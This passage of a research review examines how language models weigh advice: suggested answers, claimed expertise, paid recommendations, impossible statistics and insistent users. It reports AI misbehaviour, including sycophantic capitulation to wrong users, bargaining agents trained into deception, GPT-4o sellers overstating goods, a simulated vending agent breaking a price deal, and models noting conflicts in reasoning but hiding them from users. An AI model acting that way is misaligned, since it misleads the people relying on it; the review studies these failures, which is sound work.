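Explicit descriptions of bad intent reduced the models' shift toward the suggestion more than low percentages did. When the suggestion came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift in both models was +0.44 log-odds, enough to take a belief of 50% to 61%. This small shift is also less clearly a mistake, because the prompt describes what the malicious actor "thinks", not what the actor claims, and a liar's private opinion could be correct. In another test, the researchers put the suggestion in a mock web excerpt and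 warned the model not to rely on it. The warning reduced the shifts by 1 to 2 log-odds, but all of them remained positive.

### Could training cause this?

Guo and colleagues propose that training may have rewarded these models for following suggestions. Such a reward could come from human ratings, since raters sometimes prefer agreement to truth. Suppose a model receives a reward R for choosing the suggested answer and a penalty, with weight β, for departing from its original behaviour. The best policy then multiplies the original odds on the suggested answer by e^(R/β), which adds R/β to the log-odds. If R and β are the same for every question and source, this shift is too.

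This calculation compares a model on the same prompt before and after training. The experiments instead compare a trained model's answers with and without a suggestion, and training can change both. To test whether the explanation still holds, the researchers trained a very small model on an artificial task with four possible answers. One source was right about 47.5% of the time, and another gave no information. The researchers rewarded the model equally for following either source. After training, the useless source substantially influenced the model's answers, and the informative source influenced them more, a pattern similar to that of the dog and the professor.

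The experiment shows that such training could produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma, whose training records the researchers don't have. They also measured only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, because sampling hundreds of reasoned answers to every question would cost too much with larger ones. The results for GPT-6 Sol suggest that the smallest models are a poor guide to the best ones on this point.

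### Claimed expertise

An opinion attributed to a professor changed the answers more than one attributed to a friend. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) made finer distinctions, comparing four levels of expertise in each field. The researchers gave 11 models questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by one line saying that someone, such as a first-year medical student or a board-certified physician, thinks a certain option is correct.

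An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical exam questions correctly without help. Wrong suggestions from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, those from a chief resident by 9.3 and those from a physician by 35.6. Correct suggestions from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points. The physician's wrong suggestions also made the model more confident in its answers. Most of the other models followed a similar pattern.

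Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but their results don't show that the model deferred too much. Physicians know more medicine than first-year students, so a model that weighs reliability should follow them more often, which helps it more when they are right and hurts it more when they are wrong. In the experiment, the physician endorsed the right answer in one condition and a wrong one in the other, but the model had no way of knowing which condition it was in. To judge whether it deferred too much, one would need to know how often physicians are right about such questions and compare the shift in the model's answers with the shift Bayes' rule implies.

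In one of the paper's exceptions, wrong suggestions raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on the mathematics questions by 11 to 19 points, from only 29.5% without help. This is probably because the researchers read off the probability of each answer letter directly, without letting the models work through the problem. That method also weakens their finding that reasoning models are as susceptible as others, since the reasoning models had no chance to reason.

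*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite, that a user's claimed expertise had little effect on whether models agreed. The study tested seven models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, on MMLU questions in which the user says "I believe the right answer is" and names a wrong option. The models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. In other versions, the user claimed to be a beginner, to have some experience or to be an expert. The claimed level changed the agreement rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. Inside Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for beginners and experts largely overlapped, which suggests that the model barely distinguished between them.

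### What could reconcile the findings?

One difference between these two experiments is that Wang and colleagues had users describe their own expertise, whereas Mammen and colleagues attributed the answer to somebody else. Models may agree with a user's opinion regardless of the user's expertise. One result supports this: agreement was 13.6% higher on average when the user said "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the same belief to a third person. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the activations for beginners and experts also stayed close together in the third-person prompts.

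The labels and the models also differed. "Board-certified physician" is a familiar title that fits a medical question, while some of the introductions that Wang and colleagues used were vague or odd, such as "a Rookie in Professional Psychology". Their models included OPT (2022) and Pythia (2023). Either difference could have kept them from detecting a sensitivity to expertise that newer models show with clearer labels.

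How discerning a model looks also depends on the type of test. In Qwen 3.5 2B, any ordinary suggestion shifted the log-odds by about 2.4, and a professor's title added about 1.5. A test with a single suggestion mainly measures the 2.4, which reflects readiness to concede, so the model appears to believe anyone. If the professor instead names option A while the dog names option B, and the two shifts simply add, which nobody has tested, the shared 2.4 cancels. The remaining 1.5, which reflects discrimination between sources, favours the professor's option by about 4 to 1, and the same model would look fairly discerning. This may be why experiments with conflicting sources tend to find that the source has an influence, and why experiments with one suggestion find so much agreement.

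Titles also seem to influence small models more than numbers do. Replacing the dog with a professor moved Qwen as much as raising a predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95%. In Gemma, changing the title had more than three times the effect of changing the accuracy. Schuster and colleagues suggest that models learn from their training text which sources people find credible, which would favour familiar titles. A percentage or a tally of past reports appears only in the prompt, and the model has to work out what it implies. Several of the strongest models that Zhang and colleagues tested can do this, but GPT-5.4 largely didn't, so general ability doesn't guarantee it. An agent that relies on titles is easier to deceive, because anyone who can write a message can add "professor" to it, while a record of verified reports takes longer to build.

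## Do models discount speakers who stand to gain?

A source with a good record may still have a reason to mislead. The valve supplier in the opening example knows its products better than anyone, but it would gain from a false safety certificate. Models discount speakers who stand to gain when a short prompt states who is speaking and what they would earn. But when models rate products in real advertisements, their ratings barely vary with the speaker's motives, although differences in how this was measured may explain part of the gap.

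Both results come from *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments on models released in 2024 and early 2025.

### Advice and spied answers

In the first experiment, two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more of one colour there are. Player 2 gets harder versions of the same pictures, makes a guess, and then sees either a number Player 1 offered as advice or Player 1's actual answer, which Player 2 has spied on. In the cooperative game, both players earn a dollar whenever either is right. In the competitive game, only the player with more correct answers earns anything, so Player 1 gains by giving bad advice.

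GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each playing both roles, moved further toward a spied answer than toward advice, and further in the cooperative game than in the competitive one. People show the same pattern, but the difference between the two kinds of information is small. They moved 34% of the way toward advice and 37% toward spied answers. When asked to reason first, the models moved further toward both, and more than 60% of the way in three of four cases. How far they moved generally didn't depend on whether their first guess was right.

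The instructions made this test easy by telling the players, with emphasis, that advice did not have to be honest and that spying always revealed the real guess. The result shows that models can use such a warning, but not that they would take the adviser's motive into account without one.

### How much should a bonus matter?

For the second experiment, Wu and colleagues needed a standard for how much to discount a paid recommendation. They took it from *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, the credit-card study described earlier. In that model, speakers weigh the listener's reward by their benevolence, λ, and their own reward by 1 − λ. If R(a) is this weighted sum for an action *a* that the listener might take, the speaker chooses a message *u* with a probability that rises with the value of the actions it would cause:

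P(u) ∝ exp(β × Σ R(a) × π(a | u))

Here π(a | u) is the chance that a trusting listener takes action *a* after hearing *u*, and β is how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding message. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer their own likely reward from the message.

Suppose one of two credit cards, A and B, is better for the listener, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The better card is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth 0. A trusting listener takes whichever card the speaker names. A $1,000 bonus for card A is worth 1 to the speaker. Let λ be 0.8 for a friend and 0.2 for a stranger, and let β be 4.

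If A is the better card, a paid stranger values naming A at 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and naming B at 0. If A is the worse card, naming A is worth 0.8 and naming B is worth 0.2. Multiplying the differences, 1 and 0.6, by β gives 4 and 2.4. The stranger therefore recommends A with probability 1/(1 + e^−4), or 98%, when A is better and 1/(1 + e^−2.4), or 92%, when it is worse. Since the stranger would almost certainly recommend A either way, the recommendation is very weak evidence of which card is better.

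| Speaker | Recommends A if it is better | Recommends A if it is worse | Listener's belief that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, no bonus | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| Friend, $1,000 | 98% | 8% | 92% |
| Stranger, no bonus | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Stranger, $1,000 | 98% | 92% | 52% |

The bonus lowers the listener's belief by 17 points when the speaker is a stranger but only 4 when the speaker is a friend. A listener that distrusted all paid advice equally would lower its belief by the same amount in both cases.

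### Friends, doctors and estate agents

Wu and colleagues gave ten models the credit-card scenario and two others. In one, a doctor prescribes a drug after receiving up to $10,000 from its manufacturer, and in the other, an estate agent recommends a house for a commission of 1 to 20%. The doctor or agent ranges from someone found online to the listener's mother. Each scenario has 16 combinations of speaker and payment.

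The language models rated the recommended option from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they rated how much the speaker cared about the listener and how much the payment would matter to the speaker. The researchers fitted the rational model to these ratings of the speaker and compared its predictions with the ratings of the option. This checks whether a language model's judgements are consistent with its own view of the speakers. The table gives average correlations.

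| Model | With human judgements | With the rational model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.925 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| o1 | 0.861 | 0.705 |
| o3-mini | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.643 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.550 | 0.349 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.266 | 0.288 |

The four large models without built-in reasoning (the top four rows) agreed closely with people, while the smallest models did much worse. The three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had lower and more variable correlations. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.793 when the prompt addressed it as the person receiving the advice, but −0.141 when it was helping a user who had received it.

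It isn't clear that reasoning itself caused this. The researchers sampled the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 or 80 times for the others, and limited their output to 750 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short. Asking the other models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

High correlations also don't show that language models reason backwards from the speaker's choice. In the original study with people, a simple rule that subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence explained 31.9% of the variation in answers, and the rational model explained 31.7%. Only a second study distinguished the two. In that study, speaker and listener shared the bonus, and people trusted the advice more when the bonus was larger. Wu and colleagues did not repeat that study with language models. Their closest test is the cooperative circle game,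 where both players gain from a right answer.

Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of trust. A model that rated every recommendation 20 points too high would have the same correlation as one that got the level right. So the vignettes are good evidence that large models distinguish between speakers, but they don't show whether models are too willing to believe speakers in general.

### Sponsored videos

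The third experiment used 300 randomly chosen sponsorship segments from YouTube. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B the video's title, the channel's name and description, and a transcript of the segment with brand names removed. The models rated the product, the value of the deal to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. Across twelve combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational model ranged from −0.011 to 0.190.

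Wu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to other information in the transcript that distracts models from the speaker's motives. As evidence, they report that the rational model fits the shortest quarter of transcripts better than the longest. This evidence is weak because each quarter contains about 75 advertisements, so two correlations would have to differ by roughly 0.33 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Only two of the twelve comparisons differ by that much, both with GPT-4o. Six of the 24 correlations are also zero to about fifteen decimal places. Real ratings would almost never produce this, so the fitted model most likely predicted the same value for every advertisement in those groups.

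Noise in the ratings could account for some of the drop. The researchers collected only one answer per question for each advertisement, but repeated samples for the vignettes. For comparison, in the human data, the rational model's correlation was at least 0.94 with people's average answers and averaged 0.60 with individual participants' answers, so noise of that size would not by itself bring the correlation below 0.2.

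The narrower range of speakers in the videos could lower the correlation more. The vignettes contrast an unpaid romantic partner with a stranger earning $1,000, but every speaker in the videos is a YouTuber with a sponsor. Suppose a model's ratings are the sum of a prediction from the speaker's motives and unrelated variation. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the unrelated variation has one of 8, the correlation is 20/√(20² + 8²), or 0.93. Similar speakers might reduce the first standard deviation to 3 points, and differences between products might raise the second to 15. The correlation would then fall to 0.20, even though the model discounted motives in exactly the same way. Wu and colleagues report correlations but not the spread of the ratings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

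Some of the remaining variation may also be legitimate, because a transcript describes the product, while the credit-card vignette gives models only the speaker to judge by. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models may be using information about competence that the rational model leaves out. They also collected no human ratings of the advertisements, so people might not have matched the rational model any better.

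Distraction probably still plays a part, because prompting models to consider the YouTuber's motives raised all twelve correlations, though none above 0.312. But the models may have discounted the advertisements despite the low correlations. A model that rated every advertised product 10 out of 100 would be discounting heavily, yet its ratings would not follow the rational model at all. A more direct test of discounting would present the same transcript once as a paid promotion and once as an unpaid review, and measure how much lower the rating is when the promotion is paid.

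### Shopping agents and hidden motives

No one appears to have published a repetition of these three experiments with newer models. Other researchers have studied agents that shop, take advice or negotiate, which is closer to how people use them, but most of these studies don't isolate the effect of a known motive. One exception is a study by Allouah and colleagues, which, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), showed that shopping agents respond differently to sponsored labels than to platform endorsements.

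Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much sellers' claims influence models in terms of money. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For headphones, GPT-4o reached that point at a premium of 12.9% with "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" and 19.8% with "Recommended by audio experts". Claude Sonnet reached it at less than 2% with either sentence. Buecheler and colleagues attributed Claude Sonnet's low figure for the expert recommendation to a strong reaction to price, since all six models in their main comparison favoured the endorsed product when prices were equal.

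GPT-4o did consider whether the experts were competent to judge the product. It accepted 21.6% more for a coffee machine endorsed by suitable experts, but only 1.9% more when the endorsement came from audio experts. The experiment can't show whether the model allowed for the seller's motive, because it never compares a seller's claim with the same claim from an independent reviewer. The researchers also treat every claim as true, and if 10,000 people did buy a product, that is some evidence that it is good.

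*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models on a harder problem, in which they don't know the adviser's aims. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find the best deal among real online listings, one of which was a scam. They also had to find a safe download among dangerous websites and choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played the external adviser, with secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

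Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. In the shopping task, malicious advice lowered the success rate by 46 percentage points. Yet when asked to rate the suggested actions from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the models gave malicious suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54.

This supports the hypothesis that models can judge a message without acting on the judgement. However, the ratings are averages, so they don't show how often a model followed a suggestion it would have rated as harmful, and there were only 24 tasks. The models also weren't told what the adviser stood to gain, so they had to detect bad intent from the advice itself, whereas the credit-card vignettes state the bonus.

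Agents that negotiate with other agents are likely to encounter some that lie. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) finds, across several training set-ups, that training models to get the best price in bargaining makes them deceptive. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o sellers overstated the quality of their goods when only their reputation was at stake. They did so less when they could post a deposit that a buyer could claim if the description was false. A discerning buyer should believe a claim more when a deposit backs it, because the seller can then lose money by lying.

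Evidence on how well newer agents handle dishonest sellers is mostly anecdotal. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year and must deal with adversarial suppliers. Futurism quotes Andon Labs as saying that GPT-5.1 did poorly mainly because it had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers", and that it once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification. In a later version with competing machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Neither account measures how much the agents discounted what others told them.

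*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) comes closer to separating discernment from general suspicion. Its model customers buy treatments from model experts, who know better than the customers which treatment they need. An expert that earns the same profit on every treatment gains nothing by recommending the wrong one, so a customer who considers motives can trust it. In one-off encounters, the customers were too suspicious to buy even from these experts. In repeated encounters, they were too trusting. They bought once prices were low enough, even from experts who had a reason to cheat because their profits differed between treatments. Fraud was common, and the customers did too little to punish it. In both settings, they paid little attention to what the expert stood to gain.

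## Do models check whether a claim is plausible?

Models tend to resist false claims that strongly contradict their existing knowledge, but they often accept subtler ones. They can recognise impossible numbers when asked to review a claim, but they rarely flag the same numbers when they have to combine the claim with others.

A reader who knows nothing about a claim's source can still compare the claim with background knowledge, as in the account of vigilance by Sperber and colleagues, or check whether it is consistent with itself. If the valve supplier reports that 0.02% of its valves failed in a test of 50, a reader can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about valves, because a single failure would be 2%.

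### Claims that conflict with what a model knows

In 2024, the best evidence on background knowledge came from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024). It asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names, first without a document and then with one whose answer was either unchanged or altered by varying amounts. GPT-4o, for example, gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, when the true figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document that said 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document said 300 mg. It also accepted Sevastopol as the birthplace of a man born in Simferopol, but not "Simpsonsopolis".

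In general, models adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from their own, and more often when they had been unsure of their own. Both tendencies are consistent with vigilance toward content. But when the model was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o still adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, the rates were 90.3% and 90.1%.

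If we count adopting the document's answer as a concession, these rates give GPT-4o a d′ of 1.02 and a c of −0.79, and Claude Opus a d′ of 1.77 and a c of −0.40. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling right documents from wrong ones and less inclined to follow documents in general. As in the tests with simulated users, part of each d′ may only reflect the model's own uncertainty.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the benchmark contains errors. For example, it lists 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for skating 10,000 metres, which would require a speed of over 700 km/h. The standard prompt also told models to use the retrieved text to answer, so in some cases they adopted its claims because they were following the prompt.

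*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) reduced this problem by telling models to give the answer they believed was correct. Each short, news-style passage gave a plausible false answer to a question about a dated event. GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers about events before its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) and 92.0% of those about later events. The higher rate doesn't necessarily show credulity, because a model has little basis for doubting a fluent report of an event missing from its training data.

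A different prompt told models to check whether the passage was reliable, but then to either answer from it or decline to answer. For the earlier events, this raised the rate at which GPT-5.1 adopted false answers to 74.8%. It also lowered the model's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer.

The newest models still show the pattern from 2024. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on exam questions in psychology, economics and health that all five had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. When a document argued for the most tempting wrong answer, the models adopted that answer in most cases overall. They were best at resisting false claims on an older benchmark, where the claims are blatantly false.

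Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. Every model was much more likely to keep its correct answer when it mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on news questions, which is closer to ordinary use than the exam questions, whose documents were written for the experiment. Gemini 3 Pro accepted false premises in users' questions 20% of the time, and GPT-5 64% of the time. The chatbots tended to search for material that fitted the premise instead of testing the premise against what they found. Deference may explain part of this, because the false claim came from the user.

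### Relevance and signs of rigour

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that models largely ignored signs of careful work, which a model might look for when it doesn't know the answer. This result, too, is now mainly of historical interest. They gave Llama 2, GPT-4 and three other models pairs of web paragraphs with opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

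The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate unchanged or lowered it, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

The first result is less of a failing than it seems. A language model wrote the added references, so they were little evidence that the claim was true. The second result is a clear error, because stating the topic on a page doesn't make the page more accurate.

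Later models seem to respond more to style. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 rate 2,302 news outlets from the text of their home pages. The models flagged 85 to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, considers unreliable. They explained their ratings with terms such as "sensationalism" and "neutral language". These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their ratings, but a home page gives a reader little else to judge by. These style cues also misled the models, which rated reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable much more often than other reliable outlets.

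### Impossible statistics in a work chat

A careful style is useful evidence only if the content is sound. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models judge the numbers themselves or only the style. Each trial is a workplace chat thread in which four sources disagree about a figure and someone asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. An investment firm wants to know what share of its customers a company keeps, a marketing team wants the return on an advertising campaign, and a health department wants the prevalence of a disease.

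The sources are a senior colleague, an outside institution, an internal analyst and a third party, such as one of the company's customers. In the main comparison, the analyst disagrees with the other three sources, which give similar figures. The researchers present the analyst's estimate in six ways and change nothing else. The examples below come from the retention case. The last column comes from a separate run in which the models named the source they would rely on most. It gives the range across six models, averaged over the three cases.

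| Presentation | Example | Chose the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | "My churn model" gives 75% | 7–36% |
| Sound method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts | 62–98% |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% | 78–100% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% | 76–100% |
| Unsuitable method, statistics | Jargon that doesn't fit the task, with a measure of fit | 26–78% |
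| Unsuitable method | The same jargon alone | 16–64% |

The interval is impossibly narrow for a sample of 2,400 accounts. At 75% retention, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400), or 0.88 percentage points, so a 95% interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval of 74.97–75.03% would need about 8 million accounts. In the disease case, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two kinds of data that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75. In the advertising case, the analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in only 14 regions.

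To measure how far the analyst moves a model's estimate, Pradhan and Goley use a Source Preference Index. If *e* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *m* is the average of the other sources' figures, the index is:

SPI = (e − m)/(a − m)

An index of 0 means the model's answer matched the average of the other sources, and 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. In one trial about disease prevalence, the analyst estimated 10.5%, the other sources averaged 2.77%, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 8.5%. The index was (8.5 − 2.77)/(10.5 − 2.77), or 0.74.

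When the analyst stood alone, a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 over a bare claim. Unsuitable jargon had almost no effect, so the models did judge the method to some extent. But impossible statistics increased a sound method's influence about 74% as much as valid statistics did. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational agent would give a claim with impossible statistics no more credit than the same claim with none. The paper also cites an experiment that found a similar weakness in people, in which a meaningless equation made research look better to non-experts.

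### Where the flaw is easy to see

The 74% averages three very different flaws. The next table separates two of the cases for three of the models. It shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, across threads with different patterns of agreement.

| Case and model | Method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
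| Retention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Retention, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Disease, Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 61% | 69% | 76% |

In the retention case, where a reader can spot the flaw from the numbers alone, these three models gave the impossible statistics almost no credit. The other three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think, gave them more than half the credit they gave valid ones. In the disease case, every model gave the impossible correlation more weight than the valid one. A correlation of 0.97 looks better than the valid 0.71 to a reader who doesn't know how noisy such data are, so this error may come from a lack of specialist knowledge.

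The advertising figure may be possible after all. There are 3,432 ways to choose 7 of the 14 regions for the campaign, so a permutation test, which compares the real result with what each choice would have produced, can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or 0.00029. Permutation tests are common with the method the analyst describes, but the analyst doesn't mention using one. An ordinary t-test on the 14 regions, using the analyst's stated interval to test whether the campaign did better than break even, would give a p-value of about 0.00004. A model that accepted the figure made no obvious mistake.

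### Finding a flaw and acting on it

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message alone, told the model it was a statistical reviewer and asked for any statistical issues. This shows whether a model can find the flaw at all. Another model read the reasoning from the chat threads and recorded whether it contained any doubt about the impossible figure. The table gives ranges for the five models whose reasoning was available, which excludes GPT-5.4.

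| Case | Named the flaw when reviewing the claim alone | Questioned the figure in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 12–29% |
| Advertising return | 0–15% | 1–5% |
| Disease prevalence | 75–97% | 1–6% |

GPT-5.4 always found the retention flaw when reviewing the claim alone, but found the other two in only 20 to 23% of reviews. One author manually checked 100 of the classified reasoning traces and disagreed with the automated label for questioning on 19. The disagreements went in both directions, so the low rates in the last column are probably about right.

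Models often endorsed the analyst even after questioning the figure. In the retention case, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 65% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 48%. In the disease trial described above, Opus reasoned that the correlation of 0.97 "sounds impressive but could reflect overfitting". It then gave the analyst the most weight and listed the same correlation as one of its reasons.

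Endorsing the analyst can be reasonable. In the retention case, the alternatives are a partner's impression, a bank's figure and one customer's records, so an analysis of 2,400 accounts may still be the best evidence even if the analyst got the interval wrong. Opus made a clearer error when it counted the flawed interval in the analyst's favour.

The comparison between the two columns also has a weakness. Under the review prompt, every model also criticised every valid claim, so criticism alone didn't show that a model had detected a flaw. Pradhan and Goley therefore counted a review only if it named the specific flaw. But they don't report how often the models wrongly found that flaw in a valid claim, which is needed to calculate d′.

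The reviewer also had instructions to look for faults, while the assistant in the thread had to produce an estimate. This difference in task could explain the gap, as could the presence of other sources. Telling the models to check the numbers in the thread made some of them trust impossible statistics less, but it also lowered their trust in valid ones.

### Evidence from inside the models

Pradhan and Goley examined the internal activations of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B to find out what happens to the missing check. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. For each property, they averaged the activations for messages that had it, did the same for messages that didn't, and took the direction from one average to the other. They then tested whether the direction found in one case, such as retention, could sort messages from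 another case.

A probe trained to tell sound methods from unsuitable ones worked well across cases in the chat threads, with an area under the curve of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. After the models had reasoned, the scores fell to 0.64 and 0.71, still above chance. A probe for telling valid numbers from impossible ones scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the claim alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 in the threads. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models register whether numbers are valid in isolation but lose that signal when they combine sources.

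The scores make this evidence look stronger than it is. For the probes on isolated claims, the researchers counted a result below 0.5 as if it were equally far above 0.5, so a probe that was always wrong scored 1. For example, the direction learned from the disease case sorted the retention messages perfectly backwards. Without this adjustment, the averages for isolated claims would be 0.40 and 0.46.

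The activations separated valid from impossible numbers within each case, but the probes don't show that the models have a general signal for impossible numbers. Some information also remained in the threads. A probe both trained and tested on OLMo's retention threads still scored 0.995, though it may only have detected the extra digits in the narrow interval.

Another experiment on Qwen tested which words affected the estimate. The researchers scrambled the activations for the words describing the analyst's method and statistics, then restored them one layer at a time to see how much of the original estimate returned. The results were almost identical for valid and impossible statistics. When the analyst had majority support, these words had almost no effect on the estimate.

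Training could explain why models are better at judging methods than numbers. Published text often shows which methods suit which problems, but its statistics are nearly always consistent, so training gives a model few inconsistent examples to learn from. Results from OLMo 3 partly support this. Between supervised fine-tuning and the last round of reinforcement learning, the difference in the index between sound and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

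### Newer models and agents with tools

Pradhan and Goley tested mostly the Claude 4.5 family and open models with 32 billion parameters, and don't claim that the result extends beyond their fixed arrangement of four sources. In the swap test, GPT-6 Sol used sources' records far more than GPT-5.4 did. Newer models may therefore check numbers more reliably too, but the swap test didn't include impossible numbers.

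The assistant in the threads also had to answer immediately, with no tools. An agent that can run code could recalculate the retention interval in one line, or ask the analyst where it came from. Either step would help only if the agent thought to check, and in most of its reasoning in the threads, the assistant never questioned the interval.

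## Do models yield to users who are confident and wrong?

Current models rarely abandon a correct answer to a simple factual question when a user insists on a wrong one, but many still give in on harder questions. Some concede almost as often to users who are wrong as to users who are right. Some models that freely abandon correct answers still refuse to take actions their instructions forbid.

### From "Are you sure?" to current models

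In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models classification questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with a phrase such as "Are you sure?". Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but all ten became less accurate. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. About 88% of its first answers were right, so in every 100 questions it lost about nine correct answers and could gain at most three or four. When users challenge answers regardless of whether they are right, the challenges do more harm to models that were more accurate to begin with.

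In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in five commercial and open assistants. When a user questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by as much as 27%, even when the user added "but I'm really not sure". When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked.

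Newer models do much better on simple facts. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. A scripted user asked a question and then pushed one answer for three turns. The table shows how often the models had adopted that answer by the end, excluding conversations in which they endorsed it from the start.

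| Question | What it takes to check the user's claim | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common or clinical fact | One lookup | 1.3% |
| Easy question about a logic puzzle | One clue | 6.4% |
| Hard question about the same puzzle | Combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody can know | Not possible | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Not possible | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | Not possible | 77.0% |

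The first three rows suggest that models keep their answers when they can easily see that the user is wrong. The type of question explained far more of the variation than the choice of model did, and the style of pressure explained almost none.

Newer models still sometimes yield to pressure on factual matters. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested models as tutors and reports that GPT-5.2 failed 16.8% of the time when a student appealed to authority and 18.1% of the time under social and emotional pressure.

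In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the user pushed a wrong answer on every question that had a known answer, so the results don't show whether these models accept valid corrections.

### The same pressure from right and wrong users

In the experiment introduced earlier, Basta and colleagues used the same messages for users who were right and users who were wrong. They tested seven models: GPT-6 Luna, its higher-reasoning variant Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Ministral 3. The questions came from law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. Each set had up to 150 questions per model.

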